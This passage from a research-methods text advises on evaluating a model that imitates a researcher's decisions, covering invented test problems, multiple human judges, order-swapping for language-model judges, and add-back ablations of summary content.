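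One person may not make enough recorded decisions on new problems to avoid this. The builder could add invented problems and ask the researcher to decide them before seeing any of the model's choices. Invented problems would also help where money or a manager, rather than the researcher's judgment, settled the real decision.

The researcher is the natural judge of whether a reason sounds right, but a few colleagues should judge the same cases to show how much the verdicts depend on one person. If language models judge some of the cases, they should judge each pair in both orders. In *TASTE*, swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

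Removing one kind of content at a time can also make it seem less important than it is. If a habit shows in both a stated reason and a dissent, the model may still infer it after losing either one. This may be why the long-term memories in *ACTOR* seemed unimportant. A builder can check by starting from the finished summary and adding back one kind of content at a time. This test is also closer to the builder's actual decision about what to put in the remaining space.
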